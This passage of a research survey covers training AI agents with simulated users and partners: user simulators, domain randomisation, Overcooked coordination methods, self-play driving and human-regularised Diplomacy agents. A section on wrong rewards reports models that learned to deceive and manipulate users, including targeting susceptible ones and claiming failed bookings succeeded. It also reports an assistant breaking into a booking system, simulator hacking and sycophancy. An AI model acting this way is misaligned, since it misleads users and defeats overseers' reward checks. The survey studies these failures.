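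A gain of 12 points is still hard to reconcile with the 50.6% from human participants. If unrealistic role-playing users were the only problem, an assistant that keeps more than half of its gain with a much more realistic simulated user should have kept some of it with people. The judges may partly explain the discrepancy, because the two models that judge the cross-simulator test also supplied the reward in training. An assistant can learn to produce responses that these two models in particular rate highly, and that advantage will carry over from one simulator to the next.

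WildBench partly tests whether gains from simulated training carry over to real people. Each assistant writes the last reply in 1,024 recorded conversations, and three other models judge it against a list of requirements written for that conversation. Training with plain role-play raises the share of requirements met by 2.5 points, about a quarter of the 10.4-point gain from training with the learned simulator. When the learned simulator played the test user and the training judges scored the replies, role-play training produced over half the gain of learned-simulator training. Both the tasks and the judges differ between the two tests, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to the drop from over half to a quarter.

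### What made the learned simulator better?

The human study compared the learned simulator only with plain role-play, which invents both its opening messages and its follow-ups, while the learned simulator takes its openings from real users. On WildBench, adding real openings to role-play closed 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two, and adding personas closed another 1.1. The remaining 3.8 points, about half the gap, separate the best role-playing simulator from the learned one. Participants did not try the assistants trained on role-play with real openings or personas, so it is unknown whether people would have preferred them to the untrained model.

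Using a larger model to role-play users did little to improve the assistants trained with it. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the personas with two newer ones, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters and do better on general benchmarks. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original. The assistant trained with the larger new model beat the one trained with the smaller in direct comparison, with a 53.3% win rate, but neither was significantly better than the original. A more fluent model does not necessarily write more like a user, which fits the finding that highly rated models often make poor simulated customers.

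Larger learned simulators produced better assistants. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. Most of the improvement came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and only three sizes were tested, so these results don't establish a trend.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without any simulated user. It read the beginning of a recorded WildChat conversation and wrote the next reply, which the same judges scored. On WildBench, this assistant met 61.0% of the requirements and was level with the one trained on the learned simulator. It beat the assistant trained with personas in 57.9% of comparisons. The benchmark favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the learned simulator scored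 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. Even so, a developer who has such recordings and only a role-playing simulator may get better results by training on the recordings directly.

### Evidence that role-play can work

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *CollabLLM*. They trained an assistant with eight billion parameters on simulated users, then tested it with 201 people who had a document to write. Participants were 17.6% more satisfied than with a baseline and spent 10.4% less time.

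Suh and colleagues copied the wording of CollabLLM's role-play prompt, so that wording cannot explain why the two studies disagree. They also used its helpfulness rubric and followed its human-study procedure. The remaining differences are in the tasks, the reward and the comparison.

Wu and colleagues trained their assistant, CollabLLM, on a few kinds of task, including document writing, and then had people write documents with it. Suh and colleagues trained their assistant on whatever WildChat users had asked for and tested it only on writing. CollabLLM thus had more practice at the task on which people judged it, and its larger size may have helped it learn more from that practice.

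CollabLLM rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. It simulates several ways the conversation could continue from that reply and averages their scores, so a question can earn credit for saving trouble three messages later. The score combines success at the task, the length of the conversation and how well the assistant engages the user. Suh and colleagues instead gave each conversation one score for helpfulness, which GRPO then spread over all of its replies.

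The way each study compared assistants may matter most. Participants in the CollabLLM study worked with one assistant throughout and rated the experience and the finished document. In the later study, two assistants answered side by side, and the conversation continued from the preferred answer. Suppose one assistant asks who the blog post is for and the other writes a draft straight away. Many people will choose the draft. If someone chooses the question, both assistants receive the person's answer and can use it to write a better draft in the next round. The side-by-side design therefore gives an assistant little credit for asking good questions, which CollabLLM's reward was designed to encourage.

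The two results are compatible. CollabLLM shows that role-play training can help people on a familiar task when the reward accounts for later turns in the conversation. It did not test a learned simulator, so it cannot show whether more realistic simulated users would have helped more. Suh and colleagues found no detectable benefit from plain role-play under a simpler reward. Nobody has yet combined CollabLLM's reward with a learned simulator and tested the result on people.

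*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is also favourable, though most of its evidence comes from simulated users. It trains agents in interactive environments with role-playing users and finds that they improve if they first learn from examples of good conversations. It also reports that agents trained with a freely available simulator can transfer to a stronger one. This is useful when choosing a simulator, but transfer between two role-playing models is weaker evidence than transfer to a person, because such models share many errors.

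### Exploiting one particular simulator

The assistant trained with plain role-play gained less than expected. An agent can also get worse as its training reward rises, and *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in customer-service agents. As in τ-bench, the reward comes from checking the database, so it doesn't depend on approval from a judge or the customer.

DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in two versions that differed only in sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible next word i a score zᵢ and picks it with probability

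pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. If two words have scores that differ by 1, the model picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.1, it picks the other only about once in 22,000 times. The low-temperature customer therefore responds to the same message in nearly the same way every time, and an agent that finds a phrase with a favourable effect can count on it.

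The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward in training and improved faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The low-temperature agent's performance rose and then fell, dropping sharply on the retail tasks after about 600 to 700 training steps. Its performance did not drop with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, so a developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed the problem. The agent trained at T = 1 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

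Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking" and suggest that the agent learned to phrase its messages so that the customer gave away extra hints. The curves fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the agent had grown used to one model's way of writing and become worse at understanding another's. Either way, the agent overspecialised to DeepSeek-V3.2, but the experiment did not measure how well either agent would serve people, because the test customer was another language model.

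The same caution applies to the work's main result. Training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. The higher temperature used in training should limit the problem, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still played the customer in both training and testing. Several of the competing models were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

Specialisation to a simulator does not always grow with training. In an exploratory experiment for *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one agent trained with a smaller simulator and another with a larger one from the same family. After four passes through the tasks, each agent outperformed the other on its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes, these advantages had disappeared. However, the differences were within the noise, and training lasted only 40 steps, ending long before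 the agent in LOGIGEN began to decline.

### Users who leave things out

Simulated customers tend to supply every detail, so one possible remedy is to train with customers who leave some out. Bao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B. They let the simulated customer write a full reply, then randomly replaced sentences with "[inaudible]", at a fixed probability per sentence, before the agent saw it. The simulated customer still had all the information and treated its full reply as sent. The tests used the retail tasks of τ²-bench and ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions.

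The table shows success rates in per cent for agents trained with GRPO. "Full" means the test customer's replies arrived complete, and "40% lost" means each sentence in those replies had a 40% chance of being removed.

| Customer in training | τ²-bench, full | τ²-bench, 40% lost | ToolWOZ, full | ToolWOZ, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | | |
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
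| Full replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% lost | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% lost | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| **Qwen3.5-2B** | | | | |
| No training | 41.2 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 40.7 |
| Full replies | 40.2 | 33.3 | 74.9 | 63.7 |
| 20% lost | 34.3 | 26.5 | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| 40% lost | 44.4 | 38.9 | 71.2 | 62.1 |

After training with full replies, the larger model scores about 11 to 13 points lower when 40% of sentences are missing. Training with incomplete replies does not reliably recover those points. With 40% of sentences missing, the agent trained under that condition scores 39.2% on τ²-bench, while the agent trained with full replies scores 41.2%. Some of the other comparisons favour training with incomplete replies, but three runs of one configuration differed by up to 6.1 points, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence. Mixing customers who give complete replies with customers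 who give incomplete ones did not reliably help either, nor did gradually removing more sentences during training.

Prompting agents to ask more questions barely changed their success on ToolWOZ. When Bao and colleagues added a prompt saying that the reply might be incomplete, the agents asked five times as often after a loss, but success rose by only 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one.

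To see why, the team took 150 conversations in which a detail seemed to have been lost and continued each from that point in several ways. Restoring the lost text raised the reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, but asking after every loss recovered only 12%. A later check found that the software had mislabelled some of the conversations. In the 105 with correct labels, asking once recovered 25%. The agent needs to know which missing detail matters for the task, and a general habit of asking does not teach it that.

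Changing the training algorithm helped more than changing the simulated customer. In the team's method, STAGPO, the agent writes a hidden note before each action about what the task requires, what is missing and what it has tried. The program then compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation, so a well-chosen question can earn more credit than a pointless one. With 40% of sentences lost on ToolWOZ, the larger model reached 81.5% after STAGPO training with incomplete replies and 80.8% after training with full ones, compared with 74.8% and 74.6% for GRPO. STAGPO therefore added six or seven points, while training with incomplete replies added less than one. For the smaller model, incomplete replies added about four points under STAGPO. The gains on τ²-bench were less certain, and most configurations had only one training run.

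The marker tells the agent that something is missing from a simulated customer's message, whereas a real customer who never mentions a delivery date gives no sign of the omission. The experiment changes what the agent observes but barely changes how the customer behaves. No people took part, so it is still unknown whether the improved agents would cope better with customers who are vague, forgetful or mistaken.

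### Wrong users and wrong rewards

More realistic simulated users can only correct errors caused by unrealistic ones. One way to identify the cause of a behaviour is to ask whether it would still earn reward if every simulated user were replaced with an exact copy of a real one. If it would not, the behaviour was exploiting the simulator, and if it would, the reward is misspecified.

The decline in LOGIGEN comes from the simulated customer, since the database check stayed the same and only the customer changed. Bao and colleagues noticed a side effect that comes mostly from the reward. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed action was lost, the untrained 4B model asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead in 18%. After training with full replies, it went ahead in 78%. The reward depends only on the final database, a loophole that Yao and colleagues had pointed out in the original τ-bench,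 so asking again brings no extra reward if the customer would have agreed. A perfect copy of a real customer would usually agree too, so the user model contributes to the problem only to the extent that real customers change their minds more often than simulated ones.

The reward is harder to trust when it is the user's approval. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gave the example of someone who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. Every part of the simulation could be accurate, including the user's reaction, since a real user would also be pleased. The approval is misleading because the user cannot see what the assistant did.

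Dragan also described a study by researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere that used tasks with known correct answers. After training on human feedback, human evaluators rated the model higher, but it actually performed worse. The study used real people, so a faulty user simulator cannot have caused this.

The best-known experiment on simulated approval is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users in situations such as booking a trip or talking about personal problems. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, for instance by telling users that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone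 else, so a test on average users would have missed the manipulation.

Both causes are present in this experiment. Rewarding approval created an incentive to manipulate, which would remain with real users, some of whom are easily misled. Williams and colleagues wrote into the simulator how many users were susceptible, how they revealed it and which tactics worked on them. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are or whether the same tactics would work on real people. The team also tried mixing in safety training and using other models to filter out harmful conversations, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

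In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said one of several likely causes was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. These ratings came from real users, which supports the view that approval is a risky reward however good the simulator is. OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people, so the evidence for targeting still comes from simulation.

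Dragan does not expect the problem to fade as models understand people better. Ten years ago she worried that a robot told to tidy a room would not know to leave a house of cards standing. Current models do know such things, but training optimises a reward learned from people's feedback rather than what the model knows they want. She considers asking the model directly promising but not yet dependable. In one of her examples, a model that had to answer yes or no and explain refused to make people falsely believe they were happy, but it agreed when it had to answer only yes or no.

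If a model is rewarded for approval, more realistic simulated users could make its behaviour with real people worse. Manipulative tricks learned on crude simulations may fail on real people, but a model trained on realistic simulations of vulnerable users would learn tricks that work. Although nobody has tested this directly, it follows from the same reasoning that supports using realistic users when the reward is right.

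## Does varying the simulated partners and settings close the gap?

A developer who cannot build an accurate simulator can instead train a single policy to do well in many inaccurate ones. A robot that can walk on both slippery and sticky floors will probably cope with the real floor, even if nobody has measured how slippery it is. This method, called domain randomisation, comes from robotics, where, as Da and colleagues describe, developers vary features such as lighting, textures and camera positions between episodes. For social tasks, developers vary the simulated partner, the setting or both.

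### Average case and worst case

Write ξ for the settings that vary, such as friction or a partner's habits, and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π under those settings. Domain randomisation draws ξ from a distribution p and looks for the policy with the highest average score:

max_π E_{ξ∼p}[ J(π, ξ) ]

The worst-case form uses a set of settings, Ξ, and looks for the policy whose lowest score is highest:

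max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} J(π, ξ)

Suppose there are 20 equally likely partners. Policy X scores 100 with 19 of them and 0 with the last, while policy Y scores 80 with all of them. Domain randomisation selects X because its average is higher (95 against 80), even though X is useless to one partner in 20. The worst-case objective selects Y, which scores 20 points lower than X with each of the other 19. The average also depends on how likely the developer assumes each partner to be. If the developer wrongly assumes that impatient customers are rare, training will give them too little weight.

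The worst-case objective depends only on the hardest case in the set, so one badly chosen case can make it useless. If the set includes a partner with whom no policy can score above 0, every policy has the same lowest score, and the objective can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

Wide variation also makes learning harder, and Da and colleagues report that heavy randomisation can destabilise training. One remedy is automatic domain randomisation, which widens the ranges gradually as the policy improves. Randomisation doesn't help with features that the developer never thought to vary. For example, a driving simulator may cover every possible level of friction but contain no ambulances.

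### Ten rounds with a stranger

Training with varied partners or settings can teach a policy with memory to adapt. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with a partner who is equally likely to always follow convention A or always follow convention B, and the agent scores 1 in each round where their choices match. An agent that always plays A scores 10 with half of its partners and 0 with the rest, an average of 5. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies the partner's choice averages 9.5, because it matches half the time in the first round and every time in the other nine.

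If the partner follows convention C, which never occurred in training, the fixed agent scores 0. The adaptive agent may also score 0, because it could have learned the rule "if the first choice fails, switch to the other one". It would then play A once and B nine times. An agent that had learned to copy the partner's last move would score 9. Both rules earn 9.5 in training, so the training score does not favour the one that works with C. Training with many more conventions would probably favour copying, because switching only works when there are two.

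Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained an agent specifically to adapt to new partners. They started with 36 simulated Overcooked partners with hidden preferences, such as a reward for standing still or a penalty for picking up dishes, and for each partner they trained a matching agent to play with it as well as possible. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then learned to predict the matching agent's next move from the current state and a record of up to five earlier games with the same partner. When the agent meets a new partner, this record is empty and fills up as they play, while the network stays the same.

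With new simulated partners, the agent's scores rose over roughly the first 15 games. When the team replaced the partner without warning, the agent took between one and six games to recover. It did worse with a memory longer than five games, perhaps because old games no longer reflected the partner's current behaviour. The agent adapted much more slowly than in the ten-round example. That pace might suit a kitchen robot that works with the same cook every day, but a customer-service agent may speak to each customer only once.

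### How to produce varied partners

A program can vary friction by drawing a number at random, but no single number describes the different sensible ways of cooking soup with someone, so developers usually have to train the partners.

A well-known method from 2021, Fictitious Co-Play, varies both the conventions and the skill of the partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, used this version:

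1. Train ten agents separately by self-play, with a different random seed for each, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each agent at three stages of training. This gives 30 partners, some less skilled than others.
3. Freeze the partners, then train a new agent with one drawn at random in each episode.

The new agent maximises its average score over the 30 partners, so this is domain randomisation that varies partners instead of friction. However, the method doesn't ensure that the partners differ. If all ten runs produce agents that use the upper pot, the new agent will never practise with a partner that uses the lower one.

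#### Rewarding diversity

Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP) gives the partners a bonus for diversity. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the population's average policy, π̄:

H(π̄) = −Σ_a π̄(a) · ln π̄(a)

In the corridor example, if two agents always step left, their average policy has an entropy of 0. If one always steps left and the other always steps right, their average policy is half left and half right, with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. But two agents that each step left or right with equal probability have the same average policy and earn the same bonus, although neither follows a convention.

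*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses a measure that avoids this problem by subtracting the average entropy of the individual agents. On this measure, MEP's population was more diverse overall than Fictitious Co-Play's. In Forced Coordination, however, two of MEP's agents behaved almost identically.

Other methods reward simulated partners for scoring well with copies of themselves and badly with the other partners. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* that this can encourage sabotage. The partners can learn a secret signal, such as a particular opening move, and sabotage the game for anyone who does not return it. Such partners are diverse, but practice with them does not prepare an agent for people who are trying to help.

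#### Searching for difficult partners

Chaudhary and colleagues' own method, GOAT, looks for partners that are difficult but still cooperative:

1. Train a population with MEP and record 100,000 games between its members.
2. Train a generative model on these games. It summarises a partner's way of playing as 16 numbers, and it can turn other sets of 16 numbers into new partners that blend the recorded strategies.
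3. Freeze the model and let a second network, the adversary, choose the numbers.
4. Have the resulting partner play one game with its own copy and one with the agent in training. The first score minus the second is the regret.
5. Train the adversary to raise the regret and the agent to lower it, then repeat.

An adversary trained only to minimise the agent's score mostly chose incompetent partners, including one that stood in a corner. Training the adversary to maximise regret solves this problem. Regret is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with its copy, so choosing it gains the adversary nothing. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 60 with the agent has a regret of 140, and remains a good choice until the agent improves.

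One weakness of the formula is that it gives the adversary no incentive to choose some partners who could be excellent. For example, someone who only fills pots would score 0 with a copy of themselves, because nobody would serve the soup, but they could still be an excellent partner for an agent that serves.

#### Blocking part of the game

State Blocking, the method that Kang and colleagues propose, penalises each partner for entering a particular state. If the blocked state is a cook standing at the top of Coordination Ring, the partner can still deliver soup by going round the bottom. The partner's reward becomes

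r − α · 1[s′ is blocked]

where r is the normal reward, α is the size of the penalty and the last term is 1 if the next state is blocked and 0 otherwise. In practice, the penalty increases gradually as the partner approaches the blocked state. The main agent receives the normal reward and is not told what is blocked. It trains about equally with blocked partners and with copies of itself.

Some states are essential, such as picking up a plate, so the program estimates how much each block would reduce value, ΔV, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all blocks are equally likely at first. By the end, a block that reduces value by 3 points is about 20 times less likely than one that doesn't reduce it.

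#### Varying the kitchen

Cross-environment training varies the setting but keeps the partner a copy of the agent. The agent plays in many randomly generated kitchens. A habit such as always using the upper pot fails when the next kitchen has no upper pot, so training favours more general rules.

Varying the settings alone does not remove all conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* tests this in a foraging game where two agents score by meeting at one of two goals. Agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions when their partner was familiar. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as agents also trained with varied partners.

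Those better agents came from Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which combines the two kinds of variation. CECP first trains several self-play agents across generated kitchens and saves a copy of each at an early, middle and late stage. It then trains a new agent with these saved copies as partners, again across generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

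The resulting agents adjust to their partner's skill. In one situation, a CECP agent is holding an onion, a nearby pot needs two more and another pot needs only one. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearby pot, which the partner can then finish filling. With a beginner, it tends to complete the other pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

### Results with new AI partners

Kang and colleagues tested several of these methods in cross-play. The table gives average scores with partners from other training runs of the same method, followed in brackets by scores with a copy of the agent itself.

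| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 (158) | 41 (287) | 187 (253) | 10 (200) |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 (103) | 166 (159) | 227 (224) | 140 (128) |
| MEP | 83 (87) | 143 (142) | 205 (203) | 43 (38) |
| Cross-environment, five kitchens | 52 (82) | 175 (203) | 219 (221) | 81 (112) |
| State Blocking | 168 (246) | 316 (333) | 256 (257) | 160 (193) |

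Fictitious Co-Play nearly eliminates the gap between scores with familiar and new partners, but partly by lowering scores with familiar ones. In Coordination Ring, its agents scored 159 with copies of themselves, while self-play agents scored 287. State Blocking avoided most of this drop. It also did best with partners trained by the other methods, which is a harder test because agents trained by the same method may behave similarly.

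In Counter Circuit, removing the blocked partners reduced State Blocking's cross-play score from 168 to 38. Removing the copies of the agent reduced it to 69, so the agent needed to practice with both. Choosing blocks purely at random gave a score of 119.

Another task had many equally good conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with new partners. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with new partners to 236, and State Blocking raised it to 957.

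These comparisons favour State Blocking somewhat. Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each kitchen, and they trained their cross-environment agents in only five kitchens, although that method is designed for many more. Self-play baselines also vary between laboratories. In Forced Coordination, Kang and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 10 with new partners, while those of Gessler and colleagues averaged 138. A large improvement over self-play is therefore weak evidence for a method unless the self-play agents are comparable.

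### Trials with people

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people through Prolific to play with GOAT and five other agents. In Multi-Strategy Counter, a kitchen where the cooks can use onions or tomatoes, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method, which samples partners from a generative model without searching for difficult ones. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's score did not differ significantly from that method's or from MEP's. The team suggests that all three were close to the best possible score.

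In both kitchens, GOAT beat an agent trained with a behaviour-cloned model of people, the approach that Carroll and colleagues had found better than self-play. Training with varied artificial partners can therefore work better than training with a crude imitation of real people. People found GOAT more adaptable in the harder kitchen, but about as frustrating as the other agents.

The statistics overstate how certain the results are. One reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which no realistic difference in scores could produce with 40 participants. The analysis probably treated many observations from the same game as independent.

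In Kang and colleagues' trial, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which agent they were playing with. State Blocking scored highest in all five kitchens (p < 0.001). It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest teamwork ratings on a seven-point scale.

The trial of CECP was stricter in one respect, because its 73 participants played in kitchens that CECP had never used in training, while four of the five competing methods had trained in them. CECP still scored significantly higher than all five. Participants also rated it as more adaptable than the others, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The new kitchens were small variations on one game, so the result does not show that the agent could work in an unfamiliar home.

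Wang and colleagues gave people more time with each agent. Their 36 participants played eight consecutive games in Coordination Ring with each of four agents, then rated the agents and chose a favourite. The behaviour-cloning agent imitated the matching agents from the *CooT* training data rather than people. Hidden-Utility Self-Play trains one agent with partners that have hidden preferences.

| Agent | Average score | Collaboration | Adaptivity | Times chosen as best |
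|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

Half of the participants preferred CooT, but its adaptivity rating was only slightly higher than MEP's. Scores and ratings did not always agree. The behaviour-cloned agent scored about ten points more than Hidden-Utility Self-Play, but people rated it lower for both collaboration and adaptivity.

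None of these trials compared GOAT, State Blocking, CECP and CooT with each other, so they do not show which is best. In all of them, the right kind of variation in training helped policies work with real people. This consistency is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because two researchers worked on both GOAT and CECP.

### How much can one cooking game show?

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with new partners. In the version used for all four trials, both players see the whole kitchen, want the same thing and cannot talk. In customer service, by contrast, customers know things that the agent does not, may want something the company will not give them, and communicate almost entirely in words.

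Overcooked may also be unusually well suited to these methods. Gessler and colleagues found that it mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states, and almost any extra variety in training makes more states familiar. Extra variety was not enough in their OvercookedV2, where the cooks have to communicate. The CECP team itself recommends testing on games of this kind.

The trials are therefore good evidence that variation helps an agent share a small space with a stranger, but weak evidence that it helps in conversation. Random personas and a higher sampling temperature have helped somewhat with simulated users, but neither has been shown to close the gap with real people.

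### Driving policies trained without human data

In a much larger test, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving in the GIGAFLOW simulator, without any data on human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). The policy achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks. They report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

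One network drives all the cars, but the cars behave differently. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) explain that GIGAFLOW gives each car its own handling and reward weights. Some drivers put avoiding collisions above almost everything else, while others largely ignore collisions. The network receives the reward weights as inputs and learns to drive in all of these ways, so it also learns to share the road with all of these drivers.

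The benchmark results came from other simulators rather than real roads. In CARLA, GIGAFLOW's policy scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes. It had trained on CARLA's maps, although in a different simulator, and it received the exact positions of other road users, which a real car has to estimate from its sensors. Another benchmark, Waymax, starts from recordings of real traffic, but in the version that Sisask and colleagues ran, a formula controls the other cars once the test begins. The results show that the policy can transfer between simulators, but no human driver had to react to it.

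Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach, aiming to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They used a map of the city and networks about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. Their policies scored only 17 to 30 on the same CARLA routes, but randomisation clearly helped. In training, the simulator multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

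Randomisation did not teach the cars the rules of the road. In 63 test scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road approached the same junction. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way despite having priority. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars avoided each other in a way that worked because the same policy drove both, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

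Another failure came from the reward, which penalised only crossing the stop line. At some red lights, the policy drove round the line through the oncoming lane. More varied drivers would not have corrected this. Some of the failures may disappear with larger networks and longer training, since GIGAFLOW's policy rarely ran red lights or stop signs in CARLA.

Some policies of this kind have since reached real roads. *DriveZero* (2026) describes one trained by self-play with extensive domain randomisation and no human demonstrations, although recorded drives supplied the starting scenes and destinations. The developers put it on a small fleet and showed it driving on a crowded city road. The demonstration shows that such a policy can work among human drivers, but not how often it fails. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes real-world use of simulator-trained driving policies as limited, partly because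 many depend on information that real vehicles do not have.

According to *SPACeR* (2025), a more specific obstacle is that policies trained by self-play may drive unlike people and fail to coordinate with them safely. One of the GIGAFLOW researchers has since worked on a possible remedy, which adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026).

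## Does building simulated people from human data close the gap?

Artificial partners can prepare an agent for many kinds of behaviour, but they can't show it which of several workable conventions people use. That takes data on real people. Developers use such data in three main ways:

- They train a model to predict a person's next action or message, then use it as the simulated partner.
- They train a simulator until a judge cannot tell its output from a person's.
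- They train the agent to earn reward but penalise it for departing from human play.

### Predicting the next action

Carroll and colleagues' cloned Overcooked partner and Suh and colleagues' learned user simulator both predict what people will do. Such models can copy people's choices without the planning behind them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a chess program trained on about ten million games by players of similar strength. The version that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

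Jacob and colleagues let the clone explore possible continuations before choosing a move, using its own predictions to guide which moves it considered. This raised its accuracy at predicting the human move from 53.2% to 54.3%. A similar change in the board game Go raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but with some of the settings that improved prediction, the clone also won more than 90% of games against the original version. A better player can therefore be a better model of skilled people. This matters because an agent trained with a clumsy clone may learn to rely on blunders that people rarely make.

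### Staying close to human play

The third approach applies human data to the agent's own policy. Let τ(a) be the probability that a human model gives to action a, Q(a) the agent's expected return from that action, and π(a) the probability that the agent takes it. The agent maximises

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the agent often does things that people rarely do. λ scales the penalty.

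At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This requires Q(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every action, which gives

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), but the second is better, with Q = (0, 1). At λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e, or 0.27, so the agent takes the second action 23% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the second weight is about 2,203 and the agent takes it over 99.9% of the time. If the human model gives an action no probability at all, the agent never takes it, however good it is.

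The size of λ also affects which convention self-play can settle on. In the corridor example, suppose 80% of people step right, and an agent trains with a copy of itself under this penalty. At λ = 1, the pair can settle only on stepping right about 90% of the time. At λ = 0.1, they can also settle on stepping left, because once the copy nearly always steps left, the reward for matching it outweighs the penalty. A weak penalty may therefore fail to preserve the human convention, while a strong one makes the agent repeat human mistakes.

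### The Diplomacy tournament

Researchers developed this method for Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and units can support another player's move. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, a single DORA agent among agents built from human data did no better than average, while a single agent built from human data lost badly among DORA agents. These results would be expected if the two kinds of agent followed incompatible conventions.

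When self-play only started from a human clone, the policy drifted away from human play as training went on. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the penalty throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans each turn by repeatedly drawing a random λ for each player and predicting that player's move. A high λ produces moves like the clone's, and a low one produces moves that maximise reward. The range of λ values represents people who mostly follow human habits but avoid obvious blunders.

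Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a very low λ, 0.0001 on every turn but the first. Scores run from 0 to 1, and at this setting an advantage of 0.001 multiplies a move's weight by about 22,000. The penalty therefore barely restricts its final move. Human data affect its play mainly through its predictions of the other players' moves.

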